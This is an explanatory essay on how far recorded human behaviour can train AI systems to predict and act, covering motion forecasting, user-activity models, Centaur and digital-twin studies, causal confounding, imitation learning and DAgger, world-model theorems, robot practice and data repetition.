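Waymo's researchers measured how predictions of people's movements improve with scale. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained 84 models on 447,000 hours of driving, all with an employee at the wheel. Each training example gives the model five seconds of data on the position, heading, speed and size of nearby road users, the shape of the road and the state of the traffic lights. The model then predicts how eight road users, who can be drivers, cyclists or pedestrians, will move over the next 11 seconds.

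The models work much like language models, so software first turns movement into tokens. At each step, it compares how far a road user has moved forwards and sideways with the previous step, then picks the token from a fixed list that most closely matches the change. One token stands for no change, and others stand for slowing down, speeding up or turning by set amounts. Each example contains 176 tokens to predict, or 22 for each road user, at one every half second.

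At each step the model gives probabilities for everyone's next token, given the scene and all the tokens so far:

p(future) = p(step 1, given the scene) × p(step 2, given step 1 and the scene) × … × p(step 22, given steps 1 to 21 and the scene)

The model treats the eight movements within a step as independent, so a driver can react to a cyclist's swerve only from the next half second on. The researchers draw from these probabilities many times to get many possible futures, including some in which a car lets a pedestrian cross and others in which it drives on.

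The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters, and the largest amount of training computation was more than 100 times the smallest. The lowest loss for a given amount of computation fell roughly as a power law as computation increased. With ten times the computation, the best model would be about 4.3 times larger and trained on about 2.8 times as many examples.

At the same computing budget, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Computation is roughly proportional to model size times data, so the driving model processes about 50 times as much data. Baniodeh and colleagues think this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the rare manoeuvres, and because driving depends more on spatial reasoning than on stored facts. If so, developers could use less data by choosing unusual scenes. The team also cites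 a study of 30,000 hours of driving in which increasing the share of rare situations improved performance considerably.

The loss flattened as the budget grew, so a curve with a floor fitted better than a pure power law. The team mainly suspects its data, though the models may have been approaching the limit of how predictable road users are. The training examples overlap, with each second of driving appearing in the predicted part of 3.7 examples on average, so half a billion of them contain much less information than the same number of separate examples would. The data also describes a pedestrian only as a moving box, so the model can't tell whether she is looking at the traffic or at her phone. More hours of the same data would not remove a floor caused by this missing detail, but adding camera images might.

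Better predictions also led to better driving. After a little extra training to drive a simulated car along a route, models that had used more computation failed less often. A model failed if it caused a collision or travelled much further or less far than the human driver had.

A smaller experiment tested whether a model could predict Waymo's own car after that car was removed from the training data. Ten miles of observing other road users were as useful as two or three miles of recordings of the car itself. All of these observations came from Waymo's own sensors, so data from roadside cameras could be less useful.

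The baselines in this study are smaller versions of the same model, so the results don't show how much better the best one predicts than a simple assumption that everyone carries on at the same speed. Roads also have lanes, signals and rules of priority that kitchens lack, so a model of road users is weak evidence about how well a machine could predict people at home.

### Clicks and purchases

A company can record a customer's activity for years. *LUMOS* (Nigam, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes a model built from four years of activity by 250 million users of Dream11, an Indian fantasy sports platform. Software reduces each user's day to 13 numbers, such as how long their sessions lasted. The model predicts all 13 for each of the next seven days from up to 360 days of past numbers, the match calendar and a few facts about the user.

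The paper counts 1.7 trillion tokens and describes a token as one day of one user's activity. But four years of activity from 250 million people comes to at most 365 billion days, so the count must include many days more than once, presumably because the training sequences overlap.

Dream11 already had specialised models for five of the 13 measures, and LUMOS somewhat outperformed them. On yes-or-no outcomes, it was on average 2.5 percentage points more likely to rank a user who would do something above one who wouldn't. On amounts, its average percentage error was 4.6% lower. Dream11 then used LUMOS's predictions to choose special offers for about 700,000 users over 18 days, while a control group of the same size received offers based on the old models. The LUMOS group had 3.15% more daily users, and its offers cost 2.47% less.

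Most of what LUMOS predicts seems to be habit. When the researchers removed the match calendar, the model's loss on predicting which users would leave rose by only 0.4%, although people use the platform for the matches.

They also fitted a curve to nine training runs, which used between 2,532 and 50,000 gigabytes of data:

L = 0.507 / D^0.048

Each doubling of the data lowers the loss by 3.3%, so halving the loss would take nearly 2 million times as much data. Nigam and colleagues suggest that the small exponent, 0.048, may mean that a model needs less data to learn user behaviour than to learn language. Their comparison is faulty because they use Chinchilla's exponents, which describe only the removable part of the loss. Nigam and colleagues also swap Chinchilla's exponents for data and model size. Their own curve covers the whole loss, so the fair comparison is with OpenAI's 2020 curve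 for text, which does too and has an exponent of 0.095, about twice as large.

Their reading could still be correct if the floor is high. The table gives the exponent that would connect the same two endpoints of their curve for each assumed floor.

| Assumed floor | Exponent | Most that further data could cut from the loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.048 | No limit |
| 0.25 | 0.22 | 17% |
| 0.28 | 0.38 | 7% |

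With a floor of 0.28, LUMOS would be improving about as fast as a language model, but it would have little room left to improve. The published fit doesn't distinguish between these cases. In all of them, the gains from more of the same logs are slow or nearly exhausted, so Dream11 would probably gain more by recording something new about its users.

The paper also concludes that model size matters three times as much as data, but its own figures contradict this. A model 2.9 times larger had a loss only 2.8% lower, whereas the stated exponent of 0.152 implies a 15% drop.

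Recommender systems predict which item a person will choose, so they learn from more detailed records than session lengths. In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), Zhai and colleagues at Meta treated the items users saw and their reactions as one long sequence, much like text. Their models had up to 1.5 trillion parameters, and quality improved as a power law over a thousandfold range of computation. In live trials, the system improved the measures Meta tracked by 12.4%. But a recommender's logs contain reactions only to items the platform showed, and a click isn't enough to tell why someone wanted an item.

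### Activity on a screen

Screen recordings keep the sequence of steps that daily totals leave out. According to Standard Intelligence's *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, the company trained its model FDM-1 on part of a collection of 11 million hours of screen video. The collection is about 27 times as long as the first-person video used for NVIDIA's GR00T 2. Ordinary screen video doesn't include a log of key presses and mouse movements, so the company trained a separate network to label the recordings by inferring these actions from the images.

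FDM-1 encodes almost two hours of video at 30 frames a second in a million tokens, or about 140 tokens a second. Gemini uses between 100 and 300 tokens a second, depending on the resolution, but samples only one frame a second. Standard Intelligence reports that FDM-1 can explore complex websites and carry out multi-step tasks in design software, and that it improves consistently with scale. This strongly supports the view that computer work has the best supply of behavioural data.

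FDM-1 learns what people in general do on a computer, while *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) describes a system that tries to predict what one particular user will do next. In one example, the user was switching between a cricket match and charts of an AI model's training. The system predicted the switch to the charts but expected the user to open a new tab and type in the address, although the charts were already open in another tab. That prediction of eight actions scored 0.52. Another prediction, in which the user returned to the open tab, scored 0.72. An assistant could use either one to get the charts ready, but neither is exact enough for it to click on the user's behalf.

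### Choices in experiments

Psychology experiments record far fewer choices than an app does, but the researchers know what each person was told and could see when choosing. In *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025) used 160 experiments to build a model called Centaur. They wrote out each session as text, including the instructions, every choice and its result. The data cover 60,092 people and 10.7 million choices, or about 178 per person.

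Centaur consists of Llama, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, and a set of added parameters equal to 0.15% of that number. Training adjusted only the added parameters, and it corrected errors in predicting people's choices but not errors in predicting the text of the experiment instructions.

To test Centaur, the researchers held back data from a tenth of the participants and compared its predictions with those of the original Llama and of the models psychologists had designed for each kind of experiment. They also tested it on experiments that were not in the training data. The table converts the published losses into the typical probability each model gave to the choice a person made.

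| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Choice among three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | none |

The gains are modest but consistent, and they extend to tasks Centaur was not trained on. The comparison puts the psychologists' models at something of a disadvantage, because researchers normally fit them to each person separately.

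Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) question what Centaur learned. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, they point out that predicting a person's next choice is much easier than behaving like a person for a whole session. Suppose a player chooses between two slot machines 100 times. The left one pays out more often at first, and the right one does after the 50th turn. If the player switches once, the rule "same choice as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the 99 choices after the first. But a program that played the game by that rule would never switch.

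Centaur had a similar weakness. It predicted the next choice in this game better than Llama, but when it played alone, in some runs it kept choosing the left machine after that machine had stopped paying well. The researchers compared these runs with a simulated learner, not with recordings of people, though people do switch after a few turns. On a card-sorting test that Centaur had not trained on, it made many more errors than people, and the psychologists' model both predicted and played better than Centaur.

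The two teams disagree about a third task, in which people explore more when they have more turns left. Binz and colleagues had already let Centaur play it alone, and judged that it explored in a similar way to people. Its average score was 54.1 points, close to the 52.8 for people. Namazova and colleagues found that it didn't adjust to the number of turns left. A model can therefore score about the same as people on average but behave differently, which matters for anyone who wants to use it to simulate what people will do over several steps.

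Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur follows the instructions it is given. They took the four tasks where it had done best and either deleted the instructions or replaced them with an order to always answer "J". Centaur still predicted people's choices better than the psychologists' models on all four. Even when they left only the string of past choices, it beat those models on two. They conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns, such as how often people repeat an answer.

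That objection is stronger against Centaur as a theory of the mind than as a predictor, because people do have such habits and a predictor should use them. Centaur also did best with the original instructions, so it used them to some extent. But a household robot that ignored what someone had just been told would predict badly whenever the instructions changed.

Other critics are mainly concerned with whether Centaur explains behaviour. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, and *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that similar answers don't show that the model reaches them as people do. A model can predict behaviour without working like a mind, but one without human limits can fail in unfamiliar situations. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's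 short-term memory and reaction times were very different from people's. *Centaur: A model without a theory* adds that simple changes to an experiment can make Centaur behave in wildly implausible ways.

Centaur's developers have since collected a larger set of experiments, Psych-201, with 208,021 participants and 25.9 million responses (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026, *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*). Centaur again predicted people's responses better than its starting model did, by 0.28 standard deviations, on tasks in the set that it had not trained on. This supports the claim that it learned something general. It doesn't answer the criticism about playing alone, because the test again measures how well a model predicts real people's responses.

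The main finding was that post-training, which produces the assistants most people use, made models worse at predicting people's responses in almost every comparison with the same models fresh from pretraining. The gap was small on average, 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason, but it grew from 0.02 to 0.16 over four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models. It was largest for language and reasoning tasks. Post-training rewards correct answers, but people often give wrong ones, so it can remove some of what a model learned about human error from text.

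### Simulated respondents

Park and colleagues tested whether a language model can answer survey questions as a particular person would. An AI interviewer talked to each of their 1,052 participants for about two hours. The researchers then gave the model each transcript and asked it to answer questions from a standard survey in that person's place.

With only demographic facts, the model was right 60.4% of the time, barely better than always choosing the most common answer (59.3%). With the interview it was right 69.4% of the time, and adding the person's other survey answers raised this to 72.8%. A random fifth of the interview, equivalent to 24 minutes of talk, gave most of the benefit, with 67.1% accuracy. The interviews directly contained the answers to about one in ten questions and gave some basis for inferring the answers to another four in ten.

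An earlier version of the work became known for a higher figure. Stanford HAI's *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* reports that the simulations matched people's answers "85% as accurately" as the people matched their own answers two weeks later. Dividing by people's own consistency, which is below 100%, raises any model's score. By the newer figures, always choosing the most common answer would score about 75% on this scale (59.3 ÷ 79.5).

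The interviews did not help to predict participants' choices in five economic games with real payments. However much information the model had about them, it did no better than guessing the average choice for everyone. It overestimated how far people would maximise their earnings. Even a smaller model trained on other participants' game choices did only slightly better than guessing the average.

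The Twin-2K-500 project's results were less favourable. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) describes a public dataset of answers from more than 2,000 people to over 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. Each person took about two and a half hours to answer them. For *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), Peng, Gui and colleagues invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from sharing news articles to applying for jobs. They compared 1,784 of these people with their "digital twins", each a language model given one person's answers.

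| What the language model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with real answers |
|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

Accuracy measures how close the twin's answer is to the person's on the scale, so a 6 in place of a 5 on a seven-point scale scores 0.83. Random answers score 0.63, and adding the 500 answers to the demographic facts barely raised accuracy. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers put people in the right order. If answers follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.20 means that the twins' answers correctly show which of two randomly chosen people gave the higher answer about 56% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

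These twins used GPT-4.1, which is now old, but several newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not clearly improve the results. Centaur did worse than GPT-4.1. The twins were also too accurate on factual questions, answering almost all of them correctly. They failed to reproduce several well-known human biases, except in classic experiments that were probably in the model's training data.

Differences in the questions and the measures help explain why Park's simulations seem fairly good and Peng's so poor. Park's survey asks about attitudes and circumstances that often come up in an interview, whereas many of Peng's studies put people in situations they had not met before. Peng and colleagues also note that the high correlations in the earlier version of Park's paper were calculated across each person's answers to different questions. A model can do well on that measure by predicting high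 numbers for the questions that most people answer with a high number. In the current version, a model given only demographic facts reached a correlation of 0.73 for personality traits, although its errors were as large as if it had predicted the average for everyone.

Peng's twins were closer to the model's generic answers than to the people they stood for. The newer model and richer material seem to have fixed this fault. In Park's tests, simulations based on demographic facts still had it, but those based on interviews and surveys matched the right person 73% of the time and the generic answer 64%. The economic games showed no such improvement, so there is much better evidence for simulating what people say than for simulating what they do.

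Personal details help only if they are relevant to the question. In the Psych-201 tests, adding a participant's age, education, diagnoses and questionnaire answers made almost no difference, perhaps because earlier choices in the same session were already more informative. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) likewise argues that a broader survey isn't enough to make a faithful digital twin, so its system learns which answers to use for each prediction.

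### When averages are right and individuals are wrong

Suppose 60% of a town's residents would accept help from a robot. A model given only this figure can answer yes for a random 60% of simulated residents. Its total is then right, but its answers match those of only about 52% of the real residents (0.6² + 0.4²). If it answers yes for everybody, it is right about 60% of individuals, but its total is 100%. Choosing the likeliest answer for each person therefore makes the group look too uniform. This may partly explain why the answers of Peng's twins varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes.

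Averaging also removes errors that differ from person to person, because guesses that are too high cancel those that are too low. It can't remove an error that all the simulated people share. If *b* is the shared error, *s* is the spread of the individual errors and *n* is the number of people, the expected squared error of the average is

*b*² + *s*²/*n*

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) shows that predictions for groups can have small errors. On new questions from familiar surveys, its model assigned about 4.5% of a group's answers to the wrong option. Using the national result for every group would have misplaced only 5.6%, so the model was accurate mostly because groups within a country give similar answers. On unfamiliar questions, the model misplaced 4.7%, while Claude Opus 5.5, given a few examples, misplaced 3.3%.

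Shared errors were much larger in the Twin-2K-500 studies. The twins were more trusting than people, more willing to pay taxes for healthcare and more accepting of hiring by algorithm. Their average answer differed from the human average by 0.35 standard deviations, and according to the formula above, adding more twins would not reduce that difference. Peng and colleagues calculate that averaging all the twins' answers was about as accurate as averaging the answers of ten real people.

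## Is watching enough, or must the system also act?

Most of the records described so far show what other people did. A system that acts also has to predict the effects of its own actions, and accurate records can mislead it about those effects no matter how many it has. A model can correctly predict rain when people open umbrellas, but opening an umbrella won't make it rain. Dark clouds bring the rain and also prompt people to open their umbrellas. A common cause like this is called a confounder, and it is most misleading when the records omit it.

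### Seeing a cloth and picking one up

Suppose a camera records cooks lifting 1,000 pans. Half the pans are hot, but the camera can't show which. The cooks can usually feel the heat, so they use a cloth for 90% of the hot pans and 10% of the cool ones. Cool pans burn nobody. Hot pans burn 4% of the cooks who use a cloth, because cloths slip, and 20% of those who don't.

| | Hot pans | Cool pans | Burns | Burns per lift |
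|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloth | 450 | 50 | 18 | 3.6% |
| Bare hand | 50 | 450 | 10 | 2.0% |

In these recordings, cooks with a cloth burn themselves nearly twice as often as cooks without one. A robot that took this as advice would hide the cloths. To find out what a cloth does, it would have to compare cooks who always use one with cooks who never do, whatever the pan:

P(burn | cloth seen) = 0.9 × 4% + 0.1 × 0% = 3.6%

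P(burn | do(cloth)) = 0.5 × 4% + 0.5 × 0% = 2.0%

P(burn | do(bare hand)) = 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 0% = 10%

The "do" is standard notation for an action that someone takes regardless of what usually prompts it. All the figures are correct, but they have different uses. An onlooker who only wants to forecast a burn should use 3.6%, while a helper deciding whether to hand over a cloth needs the 2% and the 10%.

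Another million recordings would only make the misleading comparison more precise. A thermal camera would solve the problem by letting the model compare equally hot pans lifted with and without a cloth. Without a camera, somebody has to run an experiment. If cooks tossed a coin to decide whether to use a cloth, 200 lifts with one would produce about 4 burns and 200 without would produce about 20, which is enough to show that the cloth prevents burns. But nobody should run this experiment, because it would cause about 24 burns.

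Ordinary video has many gaps like this, because people act on what they feel, smell and remember. Screen recordings have fewer, since most of what a user responds to is on the screen.

### A copier that drifts off course

If a system copies recordings of skilled people to avoid working out cause and effect, each small mistake can take it into a situation that a skilled person would never have got into, so the recordings don't show what to do there.

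*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) restates an earlier result by Ross and Bagnell that a copier that chooses wrongly with probability ε in the situations the expert meets can make as many as εT² mistakes over T steps. In the worst case, after its first mistake the copier never returns to situations the expert meets, and it gets every later step wrong. A first mistake at the start therefore leads to T mistakes in total and one at the last step leads to a single mistake, for an average of about T/2. The copier has T chances to make that first mistake, each with probability ε, so the total is roughly ε × T × T/2, which is below εT².

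The table shows the expected number of mistakes for a copier that is right 99.9% of the time on the expert's recordings.

| Steps in the job | If it never recovers | If it recovers at once |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| 200 | 19 | 0.2 |

If the copier cannot recover from a mistake, it makes ninety times as many mistakes on a job ten times as long. Testing it on more of the expert's recordings would not reveal the problem, because it would still score 99.9%.

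In Ross and colleagues' remedy, called DAgger, the copier does the task and the expert labels each situation it gets into with the right action. A training program adds these examples to the earlier ones and retrains the copier, and the process repeats. If an expert could recover from any wrong action with at most *u* extra mistakes, the copier makes at most *u*Tε mistakes in total, which grows only in proportion to T. With *u* = 5, the 200-step job has at most about one mistake instead of 19. This holds only if the copier's error rate is as low in the situations it causes as it was in the expert's, which is why it needs the new examples.

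"A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning" reports a test of DAgger on a racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart that leaves it falls off. A person supplied the correct steering, at about 1,000 examples a lap. A system trained only to copy the person's own laps did not improve with more laps, because those laps were nearly all alike and none showed how to recover. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after 5 laps of training and never fell after 15. At five steering decisions a second, 15 laps is about 50 minutes of driving.

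In *Super Mario Bros.*, the system trained to copy an expert often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning program, always jumped from a distance, so its recordings never showed what to do when already touching an obstacle. Training on more of the expert's play didn't help here either.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the T² growth depends partly on the training method. If the copier minimises the same logarithmic loss that language models use, and the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the copier's total error grows only in proportion to T. Under those conditions, having an expert correct the copier brings no further improvement in general. But the proof assumes that some setting of the copier reproduces the expert exactly, which is impossible if the expert can feel the pan and the copier can't. Foster and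 colleagues also found that T² growth can be unavoidable when experts vary their behaviour, as most cooks do.

Robots may face a worse problem, because they choose distances and angles from a continuous range. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a simple copier's error can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in systems that seem easy to control. If the system is unstable, no method that relies on recordings alone can avoid this. When a copier chooses from a fixed list, as a language model does with tokens, the error grows at most polynomially. The paper also shows that copying is safe if the expert's recordings cover a wide enough spread of situations. A company that records robot demonstrations should therefore include awkward starting positions and recoveries as well as clean performances.

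### What a capable agent must know

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, asked what a capable agent must have learned, however its makers trained it. They proved that any agent able to reach a wide range of goals with several steps must contain a predictive model of its environment. Anyone who can give the agent goals and see its choices can recover that model. The proof assumes that:

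- the world has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it always has at least two possible actions;
- the agent can get from any state to any other, and the probabilities never change;
- each goal is a sequence of up to *n* subgoals, such as "reach the kitchen, then switch on the dishwasher", or a choice between such sequences;
- the agent's chance of reaching each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance;
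- the agent does not choose at random.

Let P be the true probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state, and P̂ the estimate recovered from the agent's choices. Then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)))

For example, a drawer might open on 80% of pulls, and an agent might do at least 80% as well as possible (δ = 0.2). If the agent can handle goals with 11 subgoals, the estimate of the drawer's chance of opening is within 0.20 of the true value. The estimate is within 0.063 with 101 subgoals and within 0.02 with 1,001.

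The proof works by offering the agent bets. The agent must pull the drawer ten times, closing it after each success, and its first action commits it to a bet that the drawer will open either at most *r* times or more than *r* times. When *r* is 7, the better bet is "more than 7", which wins 68% of the time. When *r* is 8, it is "at most 8", which wins 62% of the time. An ideal agent therefore switches bets at 8, which shows that the drawer opens on about eight pulls in ten. More pulls give a finer estimate. An imperfect agent may switch a little early or late, so the error also depends on δ.

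An agent that pursues only immediate goals is an exception. It has to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely, so nobody can recover the probabilities from its choices. The theorem also guarantees little knowledge of rare events. If a handle burns someone once in 1,000 grips, the error bound for 101 subgoals is 0.005, five times the probability of a burn, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions while treating the burn as impossible.

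In a small experiment, Richens and colleagues trained agents in an artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. The recovered model became more accurate as the agents learned to handle longer goals, even though every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) has since extended the proof to agents whose choices can be random and to worlds they see only in part. The extended proof comes closer to describing a real kitchen, where closed cupboards hide their contents, but a real kitchen also changes over time.

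The theorem shows that a capable agent needs a model, but not how much data it takes to learn one or whether watching would be enough. By ordinary statistics, estimating a single drawer's 80% probability with a typical error of 6.3 percentage points takes about 40 pulls, and an error of 2 points takes about 400. Nobody knows how many such probabilities a home contains, or how much learning about one drawer would help with the next.

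An earlier theorem, from *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), deals with changes in the world instead of changes in the goal. It shows that an agent that keeps making good decisions after a wide range of such changes must have learned which things cause which. Suppose a system judges whether a pan is hot by whether the cook uses a cloth. If the household starts using cloths for every pan, a cloth no longer indicates a hot pan. To allow for the new habit, the system must know that heat prompts the cook to use a cloth, not just that the two go together. More of the old recordings would not teach it this, because they fit "heat leads to cloths" and "cloths lead to heat" equally well.

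The proof covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as classifying a pan as hot or cold, so it doesn't apply directly to a robot that moves the pan. A household robot has to adapt to new surroundings and also pursue new goals in familiar ones. Richens and colleagues conclude from the two results together that adapting to new surroundings takes more knowledge.

### Learning from other people's experiments

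Judea Pearl, who developed much of the modern theory of causation, has argued that a system that only fits patterns in observed data can never reason about actions. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, reply that data received passively can still include the results of other people's experiments. For example, a language model may read a scientific paper that reports what happened when someone intervened, or a post by someone who swapped two parts of a boiler to find out which was faulty.

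To test this, the researchers built artificial systems of five variables, A to E, with different causal links in each round. An expert program changed each variable in turn to see what it affected, then used the results to make one chosen variable as large as possible. The learner trained only by copying records of the expert. In those records, D never influenced E, either directly or through other variables. In the test, however, changing D was the best way to raise E. The learner ran its own experiments, found the new link and scored close to the maximum. Its choices were much closer to the expert's than to those of rules based on correlation alone.

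Explanations helped in harder tasks. In one, the rewarded objects stood out in colour, shape and texture at once, so a learner could not tell from the examples which feature mattered. Learners that also had to predict an explanation mentioning shape later chose by shape, and explanations mentioning other features had the matching effect. The language model Chinchilla solved a written version after four examples. It could also apply the method to a feature that had never been the right one in those examples, but only if they included explanations or reasoning. In the pan example, a cook could supply the fact the camera missed by writing "I grabbed it bare-handed because it had only just gone on".

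This is a good reply to the claim that watching can teach nothing about causes, and it helps to explain why language models can use tools and find bugs in software. But the learners still had to act during the test, and their strategy failed when they could only observe the new system. Similarly, a robot may learn from recordings how to check whether a drawer sticks, but it still has to pull a particular drawer to find out. The artificial systems were also tiny, and the learners had an unlimited supply of expert records, so the study can't show how much such data a learner needs. Lampinen and colleagues expect active learning to be more effective.

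### How much practice have robots needed?

The best figures on practice come from the robotics company Physical Intelligence. In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) started with a model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations by many robots. They gave it more demonstrations of one task, then let it practise. A person marked each attempt as a success or a failure, and on some tasks an operator could take over to correct a mistake.

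A second network learned from these results to predict how many steps remained until success. If tugging at a sleeve brought the shirt closer to folded than the network had predicted, the training program labelled that movement "positive", and otherwise "negative". The robot's model then trained on all the labelled movements, both good and bad, and was instructed to produce positive ones when the robot was working. This lets the robot learn from failures, and it can become faster than the people who demonstrated the task.

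| Task | Practice in each of two rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts and shorts | 300 attempts, no corrections | Over 90% success after one round; 50% more items an hour after two |
| Assembling boxes | 600 attempts alone, 360 with corrections | About 90% success at folding and labelling; twice as many boxes an hour |
| Folding one T-shirt with the collar facing up | 600 attempts, no corrections | 97% success |

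If no attempt ran past the time limit for success, the 600 attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts took at most 33 hours, and the 1,920 attempts at boxes took at most 320 hours. Both totals are small compared with the earlier demonstrations. V-JEPA 2 likewise needed under 62 hours of robot recordings after its million hours of video. These systems seem to learn mostly by watching and copying, and a modest amount of acting makes them reliable.

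The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round and rose only after the second. Once trained, the robots made espresso for 13 hours straight and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for over two hours. But each round was meant to improve only one task, and the results don't show that practising with shirts helps a robot with dishes. People also had to judge the attempts and put everything back for the next one. Zhu points out that there may be no easy way to reset a scene in the real world, which makes this kind of learning much harder outside a simulator.

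Practice has become more common since then. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of robot policies, describes robots' own experience as a growing source of training data. It also reports that a later model, π0.7, receives information about each recording along with the recording, so that poor attempts improve the model instead of making it worse. This matters for practice because a robot that is still learning makes many poor attempts.

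David Silver and Richard Sutton, leading reinforcement learning researchers, expect the data that systems gather from their own experience to outgrow human data. Measured in hours, this could happen quickly for robots. A fleet of 1,000 robots working ten hours a day would record 3.65 million hours a year, about nine times the first-person video used for GR00T 2. But those hours would cover only the places and jobs where the robots already work, as with Ambi Robotics' package sorters. A robot also has to be fairly competent before anyone will let it practise at home.

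Silver and Sutton's forecast is most plausible for computer work, where a system can often undo its mistakes. Experience with people is harder to replace and riskier to collect. Recordings of people dealing with one another don't show how they will treat a machine, so a system must interact with people to learn that. Companies already run such experiments where little is at stake, as Dream11 did when it compared two ways of choosing special offers. But a care robot can't withhold help from a random half of its clients as an experiment, because some of them could fall.

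## Can better algorithms or generated data replace recordings?

When developers can't safely or quickly collect more recordings, they can train longer on what they have, have a model write more text, or simulate the missing situations. All three methods use computation instead of new observations. Computing budgets grow much faster than the supply of human writing, so these methods could be worthwhile even if they use computation inefficiently.

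### Reading the same text again

An epoch is one full pass over the training data. Earlier work had advised developers to use each text only once, but *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) found that repetition helps. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), the 2023 paper found that training for up to four epochs was almost as good as training on the same amount of fresh text, and that the gains then shrank rapidly.

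Newer measurements mostly agree for web text. *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?* (2026) reports an experiment that trained models of seven sizes for 1 to 12 epochs, each on 2.5 distinct tokens per parameter. The best number of epochs was about four for web pages and 2.5 to 3.1 for code. After 12 epochs, models trained on web pages were still slightly better than after one, but models trained on code were clearly worse. The researchers link this to code being more predictable. Footage of a quiet kitchen is predictable too, so repeating it many times might also make models worse, though the experiment didn't include video.

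Larger models do best with fewer repetitions of the same text. In the same study, the best number of passes through a fixed amount of text fell fourfold as the models grew 16-fold, presumably because larger models memorise the text sooner.

Some collections can't grow. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on 3.1 billion words of Polish from before 1918. Training on the same text a second time lowered the loss by about 0.1 nats, while using a model two or three times larger lowered it by about 0.2.

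### Trading computation for text

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) examined how good a model could become with only 200 million tokens of web text and unlimited computation. Ordinary training soon reached a limit, because models with too many parameters or too many passes over the text memorised it and did worse on new text.

The researchers increased weight decay to as much as 30 times its usual strength. This setting pulls a model's weights towards zero, which discourages memorising. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which is called ensembling. Each model picks up somewhat different patterns, so the averaged prediction is better than that of any one model. The estimated lowest loss fell from 3.75 nats with ordinary training to 3.43 with stronger weight decay, and to 3.17 with both.

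To express this as a saving in data, the researchers calculated how much text ordinary training would need to reach the same loss. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives the curve for ordinary training, with D in billions of tokens:

loss = 1.89 + 1.30/D^0.23

The curve gives 3.77 at 0.2 billion tokens and 3.17 at about 1.07 billion, so ordinary training needs about 5.3 times as much text. The published figure, calculated before rounding, is 5.17. It assumes infinitely many models of infinite size. The best ensemble the researchers actually trained had five models and reduced the text needed by a factor of 3.75.

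Kim and colleagues estimate that the amount of web text grows by 3% a year. A saving of 5.17 is then worth

log 5.17 ÷ log 1.03 ≈ 56 years

of growth. According to *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025), web data grows roughly linearly. If it adds 3% of today's stock each year without compounding, the saving is worth about 139 years. But the largest training sets were growing by a factor of 2.4 a year in 2024, and at that rate developers would use up a fivefold saving in less than two years.

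The saving also takes much more computation. Each of the five models had 140 times as many parameters as Chinchilla's ratio gives for so little text, and the team's usual rule for ensembles implies about 16 passes through the text. Training all five therefore took roughly 140 × 16 × 5 ≈ 11,000 times the computation of training one model of the usual size for one pass. The final system can be much smaller, because a single model trained partly on text generated by an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

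The best result of 2026 achieved a larger saving with even less text. In *q0*, Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens. Their method raises and lowers the size of the training corrections in two-epoch cycles and saves a copy of the model at the end of each one. Each new copy also learns to match the previous copy's probabilities. The final prediction is a weighted average of the copies, with weights chosen on text that none of them had trained on. After 960 epochs in total, the method did as well as ordinary training on 12.9 times as much text. Ensembles of independently trained models had already reached a factor of about 10 at the same scale.

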